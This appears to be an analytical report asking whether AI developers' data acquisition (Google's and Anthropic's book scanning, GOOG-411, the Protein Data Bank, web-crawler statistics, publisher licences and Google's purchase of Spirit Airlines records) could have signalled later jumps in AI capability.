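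The evidence that Google trained on library scans looks weaker than the evidence that it trained on ebooks. The plaintiffs quote internal warnings about unauthorised training, but these refer to Google Play Books, for which publishers had supplied digital files. The warnings could be genuine even if Google had never trained on its library scans. The plaintiffs also rely on Gemini's statements that it had learned from the text of a novel, which is weak evidence because a model can describe its training wrongly. No court has tested these allegations. On 8 October Judge Loretta Preska heard only Google's request to move the case to California and reserved the decision, according to PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026).

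If the allegation about the scans is true, Gemini 1.0, released in December 2023, was trained on data from a project announced 19 years earlier, in December 2004. The lag falls to between 16 and 17 years if the scans also went into LaMDA, a conversational model that Google unveiled in 2021 and that the plaintiffs count as a predecessor. The warning time depends on what counts as knowledge. Dyson's essay appeared 18 years before Gemini 1.0, but the first detailed public case that the scans had been used in training was the complaint, filed two years and seven months after the model's release.

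Eighteen years' notice would have been of little use to a forecaster. Someone who expected Google to produce a reading machine every year after 2005 would have been wrong for more than a decade, and then surprised by a different company. OpenAI, founded in 2015, had no access to Google's scans, yet it released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. The plaintiffs say Google's executives declared a "Code Red" in response to ChatGPT. Google had the scans, and its own researchers had invented the Transformer, but it released its chatbot to the public after OpenAI did.

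### A phone line built to collect voices

In April 2007 Google launched GOOG-411, a free American telephone service that connected callers to businesses. Callers said what they wanted, and automated software recognised the words and searched Google Maps. That October Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice-president, told the technology magazine InfoWorld why Google gave away a service that phone companies charged for. She said she doubted that free directory enquiries would make a profitable business, but that Google wanted a large supply of speech samples to train speech recognition, which it could also apply to video.

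Google's engineers soon learned that some data was much more useful than other data for predicting which words callers would say when the system asked for a business name or category. According to *Deploying Goog411* (Beaufays, 2008), databases of business names were almost useless for this, while searches typed into Google Maps worked far better. Google had orders of magnitude fewer transcripts of the service's own calls, but they were almost as useful as the Maps searches because people talk to a phone line differently from how they type. Beaufays gave the example of somebody who might type "real estate" to glance at a few properties on a map but would hardly ask for it over the phone while driving.

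An outsider would not have seen the Maps searches, because Google already had them. Ranking these sources by size would also have badly underrated the calls, because that comparison covers only the part of the system that predicts words. Another part matches sounds to speech, and Google needed recordings for it that no amount of typed text could replace.

Google added voice search to its iPhone app in November 2008, 19 months after launching GOOG-411, and automatic captions to YouTube in November 2009, 31 months after the launch. When it closed GOOG-411 in November 2010, it credited the service with laying a foundation for its voice products on smartphones. Mayer's interview, in which she mentioned video, gave the public 13 months' warning of voice search and 25 months' warning of captions.

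However, this should probably count as only a partial hit. Yahoo began offering voice search on phones in April 2008, using technology from a start-up called Vlingo, so anyone who expected large internet companies to add voice search would have been right without knowing about GOOG-411. A product launch is also not a capability jump, and Google did not publish the series of error rates that would show one. A clearer gain in accuracy came several years later from a change of method. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues reported that a neural network had cut the word error rate of Google's voice input from 16.0 to 12.3 per cent, with less training data than the older system.

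### Project Panama

Anthropic's book scanning is the best-documented recent case, because a lawsuit forced the company to hand over its records. Judge Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, then became concerned about the legal risk. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then approached distributors and retailers about buying printed books in bulk.

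Anthropic's internal name for its book-scanning effort was Project Panama. Price, citing the Post's report, quotes a planning document: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Anthropic often bought books in batches of tens of thousands from second-hand dealers, including Better World Books and World of Books. Literary Hub relays a proposal to scanning firms for between 500,000 and two million books in six months, or about 11,000 a day at the upper end.

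The table compares the project's timeline with the release dates of Claude models. Lag runs from Turvey's hiring in February 2024, and warning time runs from Alsup's order of 23 June 2025. Both apply to a model only if it used the scanned books.

| Date | Event | Lag | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Anthropic hires Turvey | | |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 months | −12 months |
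| August 2024 | Three authors sue over pirated books | | |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 months | −4 months |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 15 months | −1 month |
| June 2025 | Alsup's order describes the scanning | | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 18 months | 6 weeks |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 months | 5 months |
| January 2026 | Court unseals the project's name and plans | | |

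Alsup found that Anthropic had prepared training mixes for two models, each with a different selection of part of the scanned books, but he did not name the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably not one of them because Anthropic was still arranging purchases that spring. The evidence dates from before June 2025, so the two models were probably in use by then, close to release, or experiments that were never released. The warning time for the first model to use the books was therefore most likely between minus four months and a few weeks.

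Someone reading the court file closely might have learned of the scanning slightly earlier. The authors had until 6 March 2025 to ask the court to certify a class action, and their request covered books that Anthropic had bought and scanned. If the public version of the request mentioned the scanning, it gave up to two and a half months' notice of Claude Opus 4, but still none of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

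The better opportunity came in 2024, outside the courts. Turvey's background was a clue, and second-hand dealers were filling orders for tens of thousands of books at a time. Someone who telephoned them that summer might have learned of the buying half a year or more before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released. Journalists used the book trade this way in 2026, when 404 Media's tracker exposed Amazon's scanning while the warehouse was still operating. Bishop (2026), in *How an AirTag planted by a reporter led to a secret Amazon site*, traces the technique to a Seattle non-profit group, so others can use it too. If Amazon later releases a model that depends on those books, the warning time will be positive.

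Even an observer who learned of Panama in time would not have known what to expect from it. No known published test isolates what the scanned books added to any Claude model. Anthropic has some idea, because it compared the effects of training on different selections of pirated and purchased books. It also gave the plaintiffs a spreadsheet showing the composition of its training mixes, but took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still disputing it when Judge Alsup ruled.

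The scanned books may have added less new training data than one would expect from their number. Before Anthropic scanned a printed copy of *The Herd*, a novel by Andrea Bartz, one of the three authors who sued, it already had five pirated copies. At least five of the six pirated works that Alsup listed were also among the scans. Much of the project may therefore have replaced pirated copies with legally safe ones and taught the models little they could not have learned from the old ones. If so, someone counting pallets of books would have mistaken a change in legal strategy for a large increase in training data.

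Progress is hard to measure even in the area where books would most likely help. Alsup found that Anthropic valued books for accurate facts, orderly analysis and, above all, good prose, but prose style has no benchmark comparable to those for programming. Claude's most conspicuous progress in this period was in programming. Anthropic reported that its best model solved 49 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in October 2024 and more than 72 per cent in May 2025. Millions of second-hand books are unlikely to explain that gain.

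In 2024, researchers working with the National Library of Norway, which has been digitising its collection since 2006, trained Norwegian language models with and without various kinds of copyrighted material. Books and newspapers improved the results overall, while fiction may have made them worse. Norwegian has much less text online than English, so books probably matter more for Norwegian models than they did for Claude.

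Anthropic no longer hides that it buys books. A spokesperson told Sataua in 2026 that the company buys them through regular commercial markets and does not acquire or destroy rare ones. If these purchases are now routine, news of another order is very weak evidence about the next model.

### A million books and 170,000 proteins

Around 2002, before Google began scanning books by the million, the computer scientist Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University and partners in India and China started the Million Book Project. A partner in Egypt joined later. By November 2007 the project had scanned more than 1.5 million books in about 20 languages, most of them in Chinese.

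For someone forecasting in 2007, this project was a false alarm, although it looked like a stronger signal than Google Books. Reddy had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on AI, and the organisers promoted the collection both as a free library and as test material for research on character recognition, translation and summarising. Yet no known AI advance came from it. OCR for several Indian scripts was still poor, so many scans were never converted to text, and researchers had no method that could learn much from the rest. Some of the text may have reached later language models through the web, but nobody has traced an ability to it.

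The Protein Data Bank is much smaller, but it turned out very differently. Proteins are chains of chemical units that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists need to know the shapes to understand how proteins work. Finding one by experiment can take months or years. In 1971 researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States opened a public archive of these structures, starting with seven. Journals later began requiring authors to deposit their structures there, and by late 2020 it held about 170,000. The archive's managers estimated that replacing one structure would cost roughly $100,000, which would put the replacement cost of the whole collection at about $17 billion, hundreds of times what Anthropic spent on books.

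In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The improvement is easy to measure because researchers had run a blind contest called CASP every two years since 1994. Entrants predict shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published, and the organisers score the predictions out of 100. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score was around 40 in 2016, just under 60 in 2018, when DeepMind first entered, and 87 in 2020.

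AlphaFold 2 came 49 years after the archive was founded. The archive was public throughout, so it provided 49 years of warning but no indication of when the capability would arrive. It grew by about an eighth between the end of 2016 and April 2018, the cut-off for AlphaFold 2's training, from roughly 125,000 structures to 140,000, so a late surge of data did not set off the jump in capability.

The archive may have held enough structures long before AlphaFold 2. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt AlphaFold 2 in an open version called OpenFold. When trained on 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, OpenFold came close to the accuracy of the version trained on all of them, at least early in training. The archive passed 10,000 structures around 1999. AlphaFold also relies on huge databases of protein sequences that did not exist then, and on far more computing power than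 was available. Still, the result suggests that for many years progress depended more on finding a method than on adding structures, and that counting new structures would have been a poor way to predict when the advance would come.

### Purpose, domain and method

The five cases differ in what outsiders could know about the purpose of the data, the domain it would affect, and whether anyone had a method that could use it.

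| Case | Public purpose | Domain | Method ready at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOG-411 | Training speech recognition | Speech | Yes | Voice products within three years |
| Protein Data Bank | Sharing protein structures | Protein structure | No | Measured jump after 49 years |
| Google Books | Search, with AI only by hearsay | None | No | Use in Gemini alleged |
| Million Book Project | Free library and research material | Several | No | No known advance |
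| Project Panama | None until the lawsuit | Good writing, known only later | Yes | Effect unknown |

An observer who knows a project's stated purpose and domain knows what to measure, which was speech after Mayer's interview and protein structure for the Protein Data Bank. Predicting when the capability will arrive depends mostly on knowing whether a method exists that can use the data. In 2007 engineers already had speech recognisers that improved with more recorded speech, and products followed within two years. For proteins, the best clue to timing was the CASP result of December 2018, when DeepMind's first entry raised the top score on the hardest proteins by nearly half. Someone who knew about the archive and took that result seriously had almost two years' warning of AlphaFold 2, which was far more useful than the 47 years of warning from the archive alone.

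These criteria are easier to apply in hindsight. All five cases are famous, and only GOOG-411 met every condition from the start, so they support a hypothesis rather than a rule. Checking whether a method exists to use the data has also become less useful for text, because pretraining can now use almost any book. Analysts therefore have to distinguish purchases by purpose and domain, which companies can keep secret, as Anthropic did, unless a lawsuit or disclosure law forces them to explain.

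## Web crawling and what its scale reveals

Outsiders can get far more measurements of crawling than of any other way of acquiring data, because a crawler has to send a request to every website it copies. Site owners, and the companies that carry their traffic, can count those requests. A company that buys books, by contrast, can do so through dealers without giving its name.

### What a website records about a crawler

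A crawler starts with a list of web addresses. It requests a page, saves it, adds its links to the list and moves to the next address. Before crawling a new site, it is supposed to fetch robots.txt, a file in which the site's owner states which pages each crawler may visit and how long to wait between requests. The file is not legally binding, and a crawler's operator can ignore it.

A site's server adds a line to its log for every request. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) collected 3.9 million of these lines from 36 websites at their university over 40 days. Each line gave the time, the page, the number of bytes sent, whether the request succeeded, the network it came from and the user agent, which is the name the visitor's software gives for itself. For example, OpenAI's training crawler uses the name GPTBot.

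The number of visits a crawler makes is a poor guide to how much text it takes. In these logs, a search-engine crawler named YisouSpider and Apple's Applebot each made about 120,000 visits, but YisouSpider downloaded 8.23 gigabytes and Applebot only 0.21. Crawlers also return to pages they already have. The known crawlers together visited only 6,347 different pages, so Applebot must have averaged at least 18 visits to each page it accessed.

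Kim and colleagues also posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt on one busy site, for two weeks each, and found that crawlers complied less as the rules tightened. Some of the apparent violations came from impostors using a well-known crawler's name, so a violation may not be a sign that the named crawler's owner is in a hurry for data.

Network operators can observe more crawling than any one site can. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20 per cent of the web sits behind Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Cloudflare can compare crawlers across all those sites, but its public reports mostly give shares of requests and growth rates, so outsiders don't know how many pages each crawler has copied.

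### From pages to training tokens

Suppose an observer learned that a crawler had fetched 1 billion different pages. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024) that an average web page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and that a token takes up about 4 bytes. An average page therefore holds about 1,750 tokens, and a billion pages hold about 1.75 trillion. The download would be 10 to 20 times larger than the text, because pages also contain layout code and scripts.

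Developers discard most of this text. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much harm to the model. That would leave 175 to 700 billion tokens. OpenAI was much stricter when it prepared GPT-3's training data in 2020. It cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 1.3 per cent, partly because the same pages recurred in crawls from different months. At that rate, a billion pages would yield only 22 billion tokens.

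The highest estimate is about 30 times the lowest, and the difference depends on filters that outsiders cannot inspect. Even 700 billion tokens would be just over 2 per cent of the 30 trillion that Meta used for one model. Studies of server logs cannot narrow the range because, as *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) points out, they measure whether bots fetch a page or have permission to, but not what happens as a result.

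### Common Crawl, GPT-2 and GPT-3

The non-profit Common Crawl began copying the web in 2008, and by late 2011 it had opened its archive of about 5 billion pages to the public. Even at OpenAI's strict rate, those pages would have yielded about 110 billion tokens, roughly ten times as much text as GPT-2 learned from seven years later. In 2014 researchers at Stanford trained GloVe on 840 billion tokens from Common Crawl, more than the 300 billion that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. GloVe produced lists of numbers that represented the meanings of single words. It could not write a sentence, and nobody yet had a method that could get much more out of the text.

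In February 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, which could write fluent passages. OpenAI had considered training it on Common Crawl but judged the quality too poor, so it collected pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three. The 45 million links yielded about 8 million documents after cleaning. Requests spread across so many sites would hardly have stood out in any one site's log, and OpenAI did not announce its web crawler, GPTBot, until 2023. The public learned about the collection from the paper that introduced GPT-2, and so had no advance warning of the model.

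For GPT-3 (May 2020), OpenAI went back to Common Crawl and trained a filter to select pages that resembled text of known quality. The filtered crawl supplied 60 per cent of the training mix. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the best earlier model. This was a clear capability jump, although GPT-3 also had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. OpenAI had downloaded an existing archive, so website owners saw only Common Crawl's crawler, which had been visiting their sites for years.

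As a signal, the archive's existence gave more than eight years' warning of GPT-3 but no indication of the date. Its growth didn't indicate the date either, because from 2014 Common Crawl's monthly crawls mostly held between one and three and a half billion pages, with no surge before either model. The best clues came from research on methods, as they had for protein structures. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper reported that even the largest version had not learned all it could from its training text, which gave readers 15 months' notice that a larger model would probably do better. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, OpenAI published scaling laws that quantified the expected improvement.

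### ByteDance's crawler in 2024

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, is the best candidate for a newcomer whose crawling surged before its models became competitive. *TikTok's parent launched a web scraper* (Hays, 2024) reported in October 2024 that ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, had appeared that April. According to Kasada, which sells protection against bots, Bytespider was collecting data at about 25 times the rate of OpenAI's GPTBot and 3,000 times that of Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Kasada's data also showed huge spikes in Bytespider's activity in each of the previous six weeks. A year earlier, ByteDance had reportedly been so far behind that it used OpenAI's technology to help build its own model.

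Better models followed. In January 2025 ByteDance released Doubao 1.5 Pro, which matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several benchmarks in ByteDance's own tests. In April 2025 it announced Seed1.5-Thinking, which scored 86.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for DeepSeek's R1 model. If ByteDance began collecting in April 2024 and used the pages for Doubao 1.5 Pro, the model came out nine months after collection began. In July 2024 Cloudflare named Bytespider the most active AI crawler, which would have given about six months' warning.

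The April start date is probably wrong, although the case looks like a successful early warning if it is right. Webmasters had found Bytespider in their logs as early as 2018, according to PPC Land, and ByteDance had built it for a search engine, Toutiao Search. British publishers were complaining about it by December 2023. Cloudflare's July ranking covered the previous year, according to Digital Watch's *Bytespider tops list of AI crawlers, Cloudflare finds*, so Bytespider was already crawling heavily well before April. PPC Land concludes that ByteDance expanded an old search crawler for AI training during 2023 and 2024, so there is no clear start date for measuring the lag.

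The size of the surge is equally uncertain. Kasada's figures put the ratio of Bytespider's activity to ClaudeBot's at 3,000 to 1. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* reports that Bytespider made 42 per cent of requests from AI crawlers in May 2024 and ClaudeBot 27 per cent, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. The two companies protect different websites and measured at different times, but that can hardly explain so large a gap unless the crawlers concentrate on very different sites. An observer would have judged ByteDance's lead over Anthropic to be enormous or modest depending on which company's data they used.

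Comparing ByteDance with other developers weakens the case further. The table lists each company's share in Cloudflare's May 2024 data and a prominent model the company released in the following year.

| Company | Share of AI crawler requests, May 2024 | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 42% | Doubao 1.5 Pro, January 2025 |
| Anthropic | 27% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 |
| Amazon | 21% | Nova Pro, December 2024 |
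| OpenAI | 5% | o1-preview, September 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Not in the top five | R1, January 2025 |

OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 brought the large advances in mathematical reasoning, while Amazon's Nova Pro had much less impact. A forecaster who ranked these companies by crawling would have expected more from Amazon than from the other two. The same forecaster would also have been misled about Meta, whose share of AI crawler traffic rose from 2.4 to 17.7 per cent in the year to July 2025. The Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 disappointed many developers.

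ByteDance's models also kept improving as its declared crawling fell sharply. Cloudflare recorded 85 per cent fewer requests from the company's Bytespider crawler in May 2025 than a year earlier. ByteDance may have collected what it needed, been blocked more often or switched to crawlers under other names. In its paper on Seed1.5-Thinking, the company attributes the model's strength largely to reinforcement learning, a part of post-training. Nobody outside the company has shown that the crawled pages went into either model, so the crawling may have contributed little to the improvement that followed it.

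ByteDance's more recent crawling could test the signal in advance. Bytespider's share of AI crawler traffic rose from about 3.5 per cent in early spring 2026 to 10.25 per cent in May, according to analyses of Cloudflare data cited by PPC Land. If nine months were a typical lag, ByteDance's next capability jump would come around February 2027, but one doubtful case is a weak basis for that forecast. The rise had also reversed by September, when *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (Elbeyoglu, 2026) put Bytespider's share at 3.3 per cent. ClaudeBot's share rose and fell in a similar way, doubling between May and June 2026 and returning to its January level by August. Elbeyoglu interprets this as a round of re-crawling, in which case it brought in few new pages.

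### Training, search and fetching for users

AI companies crawl for reasons other than training. Their search crawlers build indexes that chatbots use to find and cite pages. Other bots fetch a page when a user asks about it, which Cloudflare counts as user action. This traffic grows when more people use a chatbot, even if the company collects nothing for its next model. User-action crawling grew more than 15-fold in 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *Googlebot dominates web crawling in 2025 as AI bots surge*.

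TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives the split for AI crawlers on Cloudflare's network, as it stood on 1 October 2026:

| Declared purpose | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40.8% | 49.9% | 47.6% |
| Mixed | 55.6% | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| Search | 1.3% | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| User action | 1.8% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Purpose not declared | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

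Less than half of the latest traffic is declared as training, so the total could easily change for other reasons. OpenAI's crawling has moved towards search. Elbeyoglu calculates that search and user bots made 19 per cent of OpenAI's AI-bot requests in January 2026 and 45 per cent in September. Over the same months, GPTBot's share of all AI-bot traffic fell from 12.6 to 6.2 per cent. This fall was not a sign of slowing progress, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics that September. GPTBot may not even have made fewer requests, because its share would also fall if other crawlers made more.

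More than a third of requests come from mixed-purpose crawlers, so watching only the training figure would not solve the problem. Googlebot is the largest of these crawlers. Site owners can refuse AI training by naming Google-Extended in robots.txt, but Cloudflare notes that no crawler of that name ever appears in a log. Googlebot fetches the page either way, and Google decides afterwards how to use it. An observer therefore cannot tell from the traffic when Google is gathering text for a new model.

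Even the historical figures keep changing. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* put training at 79 per cent of AI crawling in July 2025, while the series in the table, which includes Googlebot, gives 41 per cent for that quarter. Cloudflare also reclassified crawlers twice in three months during 2026. TechnologyChecker found that the search share for August 2026 fell from 16.5 to 8.4 per cent between two downloads. A forecaster could mistake such a reclassification for a sudden rise in training crawls, so any test of the signal needs a saved copy of the data with its download date.

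### How much public text is left

Crawling can give early warning of new capabilities only while useful text remains to be collected. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that Common Crawl held about 130 trillion tokens and the web pages indexed by search engines about 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. After removing poor text and allowing for several training passes over the rest, they put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens. The largest training datasets then held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, or about a year earlier if they trained smaller models on more text.

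In an earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, the team expected high-quality text to run out around 2024. They became more optimistic after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than hand-picked sources.

The figures developers have published since 2024 fall short of the forecast growth. At the forecast rate, 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would grow to about 58 trillion in 2026. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) lists 36 trillion tokens for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion for DeepSeek's model. Both are little more than a tenth of the estimated stock of public text, so by this count it has not run out.

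Others think the useful part has already run out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading AI researchers have publicly declared the supply of high-quality human text exhausted, a state they call "peak data". The two views may partly reflect different standards of quality. The strongest American developers no longer publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders can't check how close these developers are to the limit.

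New pages also add less human writing than they used to. Since January 2025, more than half of newly published online articles have been AI-generated, according to research cited by Stanford HAI. A crawler could therefore fetch twice as many new pages as in 2020 without collecting any more human writing. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced automatic text because training on it can make its models worse.

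### What crawler statistics leave out

Crawler statistics depend on operators giving their bots recognisable names. In the logs Kim and colleagues studied, only 405 of 19,250 user agents belonged to known bots, and these made 42 per cent of the visits. The rest came from people and anonymous software. Cloudflare's category for undeclared purposes covers identified crawlers whose operators have not said what they are for, so it leaves out anonymous ones. A developer that wanted to hide a large crawl could use an ordinary browser's name and rent IP addresses from many networks.

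A developer could also let someone else do the crawling. Common Crawl's pages helped train GPT-3 and many later models, yet its bot made only 0.1 per cent of AI crawler requests in July 2025, by Cloudflare's count. Developers can also buy crawls from commercial suppliers, in which case website operators would see the supplier's visits but not know who the customer was.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each contain around a quadrillion tokens, several times Common Crawl's total. Meta or ByteDance could train on posts from its own services without crawling anyone else's website. Privacy law and the low quality of much of this text limit its use, so the advantage is probably smaller than the token count suggests. Weiss and colleagues say that Google can reach about twice as much information as other leading AI companies, because sites that block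 Googlebot risk disappearing from its search results. Cloudflare, which sells tools for controlling crawlers, has a commercial interest in this complaint.

Blocking by publishers makes crawler traffic even harder to interpret. In mid-2024, 2.98 per cent of the top million websites on Cloudflare's network blocked or challenged AI bots. Elbeyoglu reports that by September 2026, 38.1 per cent of all crawler requests ended in an error, such as a refusal or a missing page, and refusals alone made up 23.8 per cent. On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) began blocking training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements, for websites that newly join its network. Requests may now rise because a crawler is repeatedly trying to get past a block, or fall because its owner has signed a licence and receives the same articles directly from the publisher.

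## Licences and purchases of private archives

A contract is easier to interpret than crawler traffic in one respect, because it has a named buyer and seller. Reporters often find out the price as well. But outsiders seldom learn exactly what the buyer may do with the material, and any forecast of new abilities depends on those terms.

### What the money pays for

AI companies pay publishers for several things, often in one contract. A training licence lets a company use articles to adjust a model's parameters, which can give the model new knowledge or skills. A retrieval licence lets a chatbot look up articles when a user asks a question, which doesn't change the model. A display licence lets the company show users headlines, extracts or summaries. A payment may also settle a legal claim over past copying.

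In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 pirated books, to settle the authors' suit that had exposed Project Panama. The settlement released Anthropic from past claims but gave it no licence for future training, and Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files. This was one of the largest payments, but it brought Anthropic no new text, so ranking deals by price would overstate how much this one was likely to improve its models.

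Rob Kelly, who once ran a content-licensing business and now hosts a show about media and AI, keeps a list of AI content deals. It had reached 99 deals by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The earliest entry is a $100 million arrangement between The New York Times and Google. The Wall Street Journal's 2023 report on that arrangement described payments for distributing articles, selling subscriptions and trying out advertising products, so few readers would have classed it as an AI deal at the time.

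Kelly found that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. Training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 per cent, while retrieval and other uses when a model answers a question are catching up. The decline may be smaller than it looks, because a deal can include training without emphasising it. Still, an observer who assumed that every new licence was mainly for a training run would now be wrong about half of them or more. Kelly can also count only disclosed deals. A developer has good reason to keep quiet about licensing an unusual archive for training, so the public list probably leans towards deals that both sides were happy to advertise.

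### Three licences compared

| Deal | Date | Reported terms | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year for a live feed of posts, for training and display | Reddit posts in Google's AI answers, May 2024 |
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | $250 million over five years for current and archived articles, for display and product improvement | ChatGPT search, October 2024 |
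| Yelp and OpenAI | By September 2026 | Includes a button for requesting quotes from local businesses | No measured change in ability |

News Corp owns The Wall Street Journal, The Times of London and many other newspapers. If ten of its titles had each published 200 articles a day for 20 years, at 1,000 tokens an article, the archive would hold about 15 billion tokens, or 0.05 per cent of the 30 trillion that Meta used for one model. That is too little to matter by volume in pretraining, so an observer should have expected the deal to show up in a product rather than in test scores. It did so five months after the deal, when OpenAI launched a search function in ChatGPT and listed News Corp among its publishing partners.

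Readers of the terms of OpenAI's deal with News Corp, announced in May 2024, could have guessed that OpenAI was planning a news product. They could have guessed this almost as easily from its earlier, similar deals with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and the Financial Times. A search function is also not a capability jump, because it gives the model newer facts but does not make it better at reasoning about them.

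The Reddit deal looks more promising as a signal because Google's announcement mentioned training. PPC Land (2026) gives the price as roughly $60 million a year and reports a claim by Reddit's leadership that the site supplied about a third of one major model's training text. Reddit sells this text, so it has an interest in a high figure. The deal's clearest public effect came in May 2024, when Google's new AI answers advised a user to put glue on pizza, a suggestion readers traced to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Google's system had retrieved the post, so the episode is not evidence of what its models had learned in training.

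Google's Gemini models improved greatly over the next year, but so did OpenAI's and Anthropic's. OpenAI signed its own licence with Reddit in May 2024. Anthropic had none, and Reddit sued it in June 2025 for taking posts without permission. An observer therefore could not have used the licences to tell which companies would advance. The posts had also been open to crawlers for years, and Google was largely buying a cleaner and faster supply with less legal risk.

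Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, made a deal with a different aim. A user who asks ChatGPT for a plumber can request a quote inside the answer, which gives Yelp a potential customer. Kelly calls this licensing content to commerce and expects The New York Times to settle its suit against OpenAI on similar terms, with the newspaper selling subscriptions, games and recipes through the chatbot. Payments on such terms would be better evidence of where OpenAI hopes to earn revenue than of what its next model will be able to do.

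### Google buys an airline's correspondence

A private archive gives its buyer material that no crawler can reach. Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, filed for bankruptcy in August 2025, stopped flying on 2 May 2026 and auctioned its internal records on 14 August. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* relays Business Insider's account of the bidding. Google opened at $5 million, and Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, countered with $5.2 million. Mercor then offered $7 million on condition that it could take the raw records and remove the personal details itself. Google won at $10 million, with Mercor as the backup buyer at $7.5 million.

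According to PPC Land's review of the court filing, Google bought 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, almost 38 million stored files and 667,563 IT support requests. The purchase also included about 30 million lines of code with their full change history, records of 763,391 flights and some five million crew assignments. Spirit kept its customer profiles, 31 million recordings of customer calls and nearly 16 million customer chats.

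At 200 tokens per email and 20 per Teams message, the correspondence would come to 30 billion tokens of plain text. That is about 0.1 per cent of Meta's 30 trillion, and much of it would be quoted replies and automatic notices. On these assumptions, Google paid around eight times as much per token as Anthropic paid for second-hand books, even before the cost of removing personal details, so it presumably wanted something other than volume.

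A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the data "can be helpful in improving our products and AI models". Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reported that Google was expected to use the data to train language models.

The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds, and 121 members of Congress criticised the sale. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November after Google accepted further restrictions. *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, 2026) called the restrictions a historic win for workers' privacy. *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the union's withdrawal allowed the sale to proceed. Google agreed to exclude health records, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary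 files, and identity documents, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026). After a contractor removes the personal details, an independent assessor chosen together with the union must review the data. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November.

This sale is an unusually good signal for an outside observer. The buyer, price, contents and general purpose all became public before Google received the files, because an American bankruptcy court must approve such a sale and let creditors and others object. But Google had signed a confidentiality agreement with Spirit on 18 June, so it was studying the archive about two months before the public learned who had won it.

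### From an inbox to a practice task

Office records are useful for training because they show how a problem moved through an organisation. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, gives a simple example. An employee files a ticket because they cannot log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause in a chat, somebody emails the solution, and the code archive records the repair. Together, these otherwise dull records document a job from start to finish.

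A developer can turn such a job into a training exercise. Engineers restore the code to its state before the repair, put the earlier messages and files into a mock workplace, and give the ticket to an AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of actions with software. The agent searches the messages, looks for the fault and changes the code. A program then checks whether the login works. Engineers can use the original repair, which stays hidden from the agent, to write this check. The agent makes many attempts, and training reinforces the kinds of steps that led to success. Researchers had already built software tests such as SWE-bench from public code in much the same way, so Google had a method ready for this part of the archive.

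The exercise works only if the records stay connected. The sale agreement requires the contractor that removes personal details to preserve "referential integrity", meaning the links between records. If the contractor replaces an engineer's name with a number in an email, the same number has to appear in the ticket and the code history. The Next Web points out that these links make the archive valuable for training agents but also make its anonymity easier to break, since someone who identifies a person in one record can follow them through the rest.

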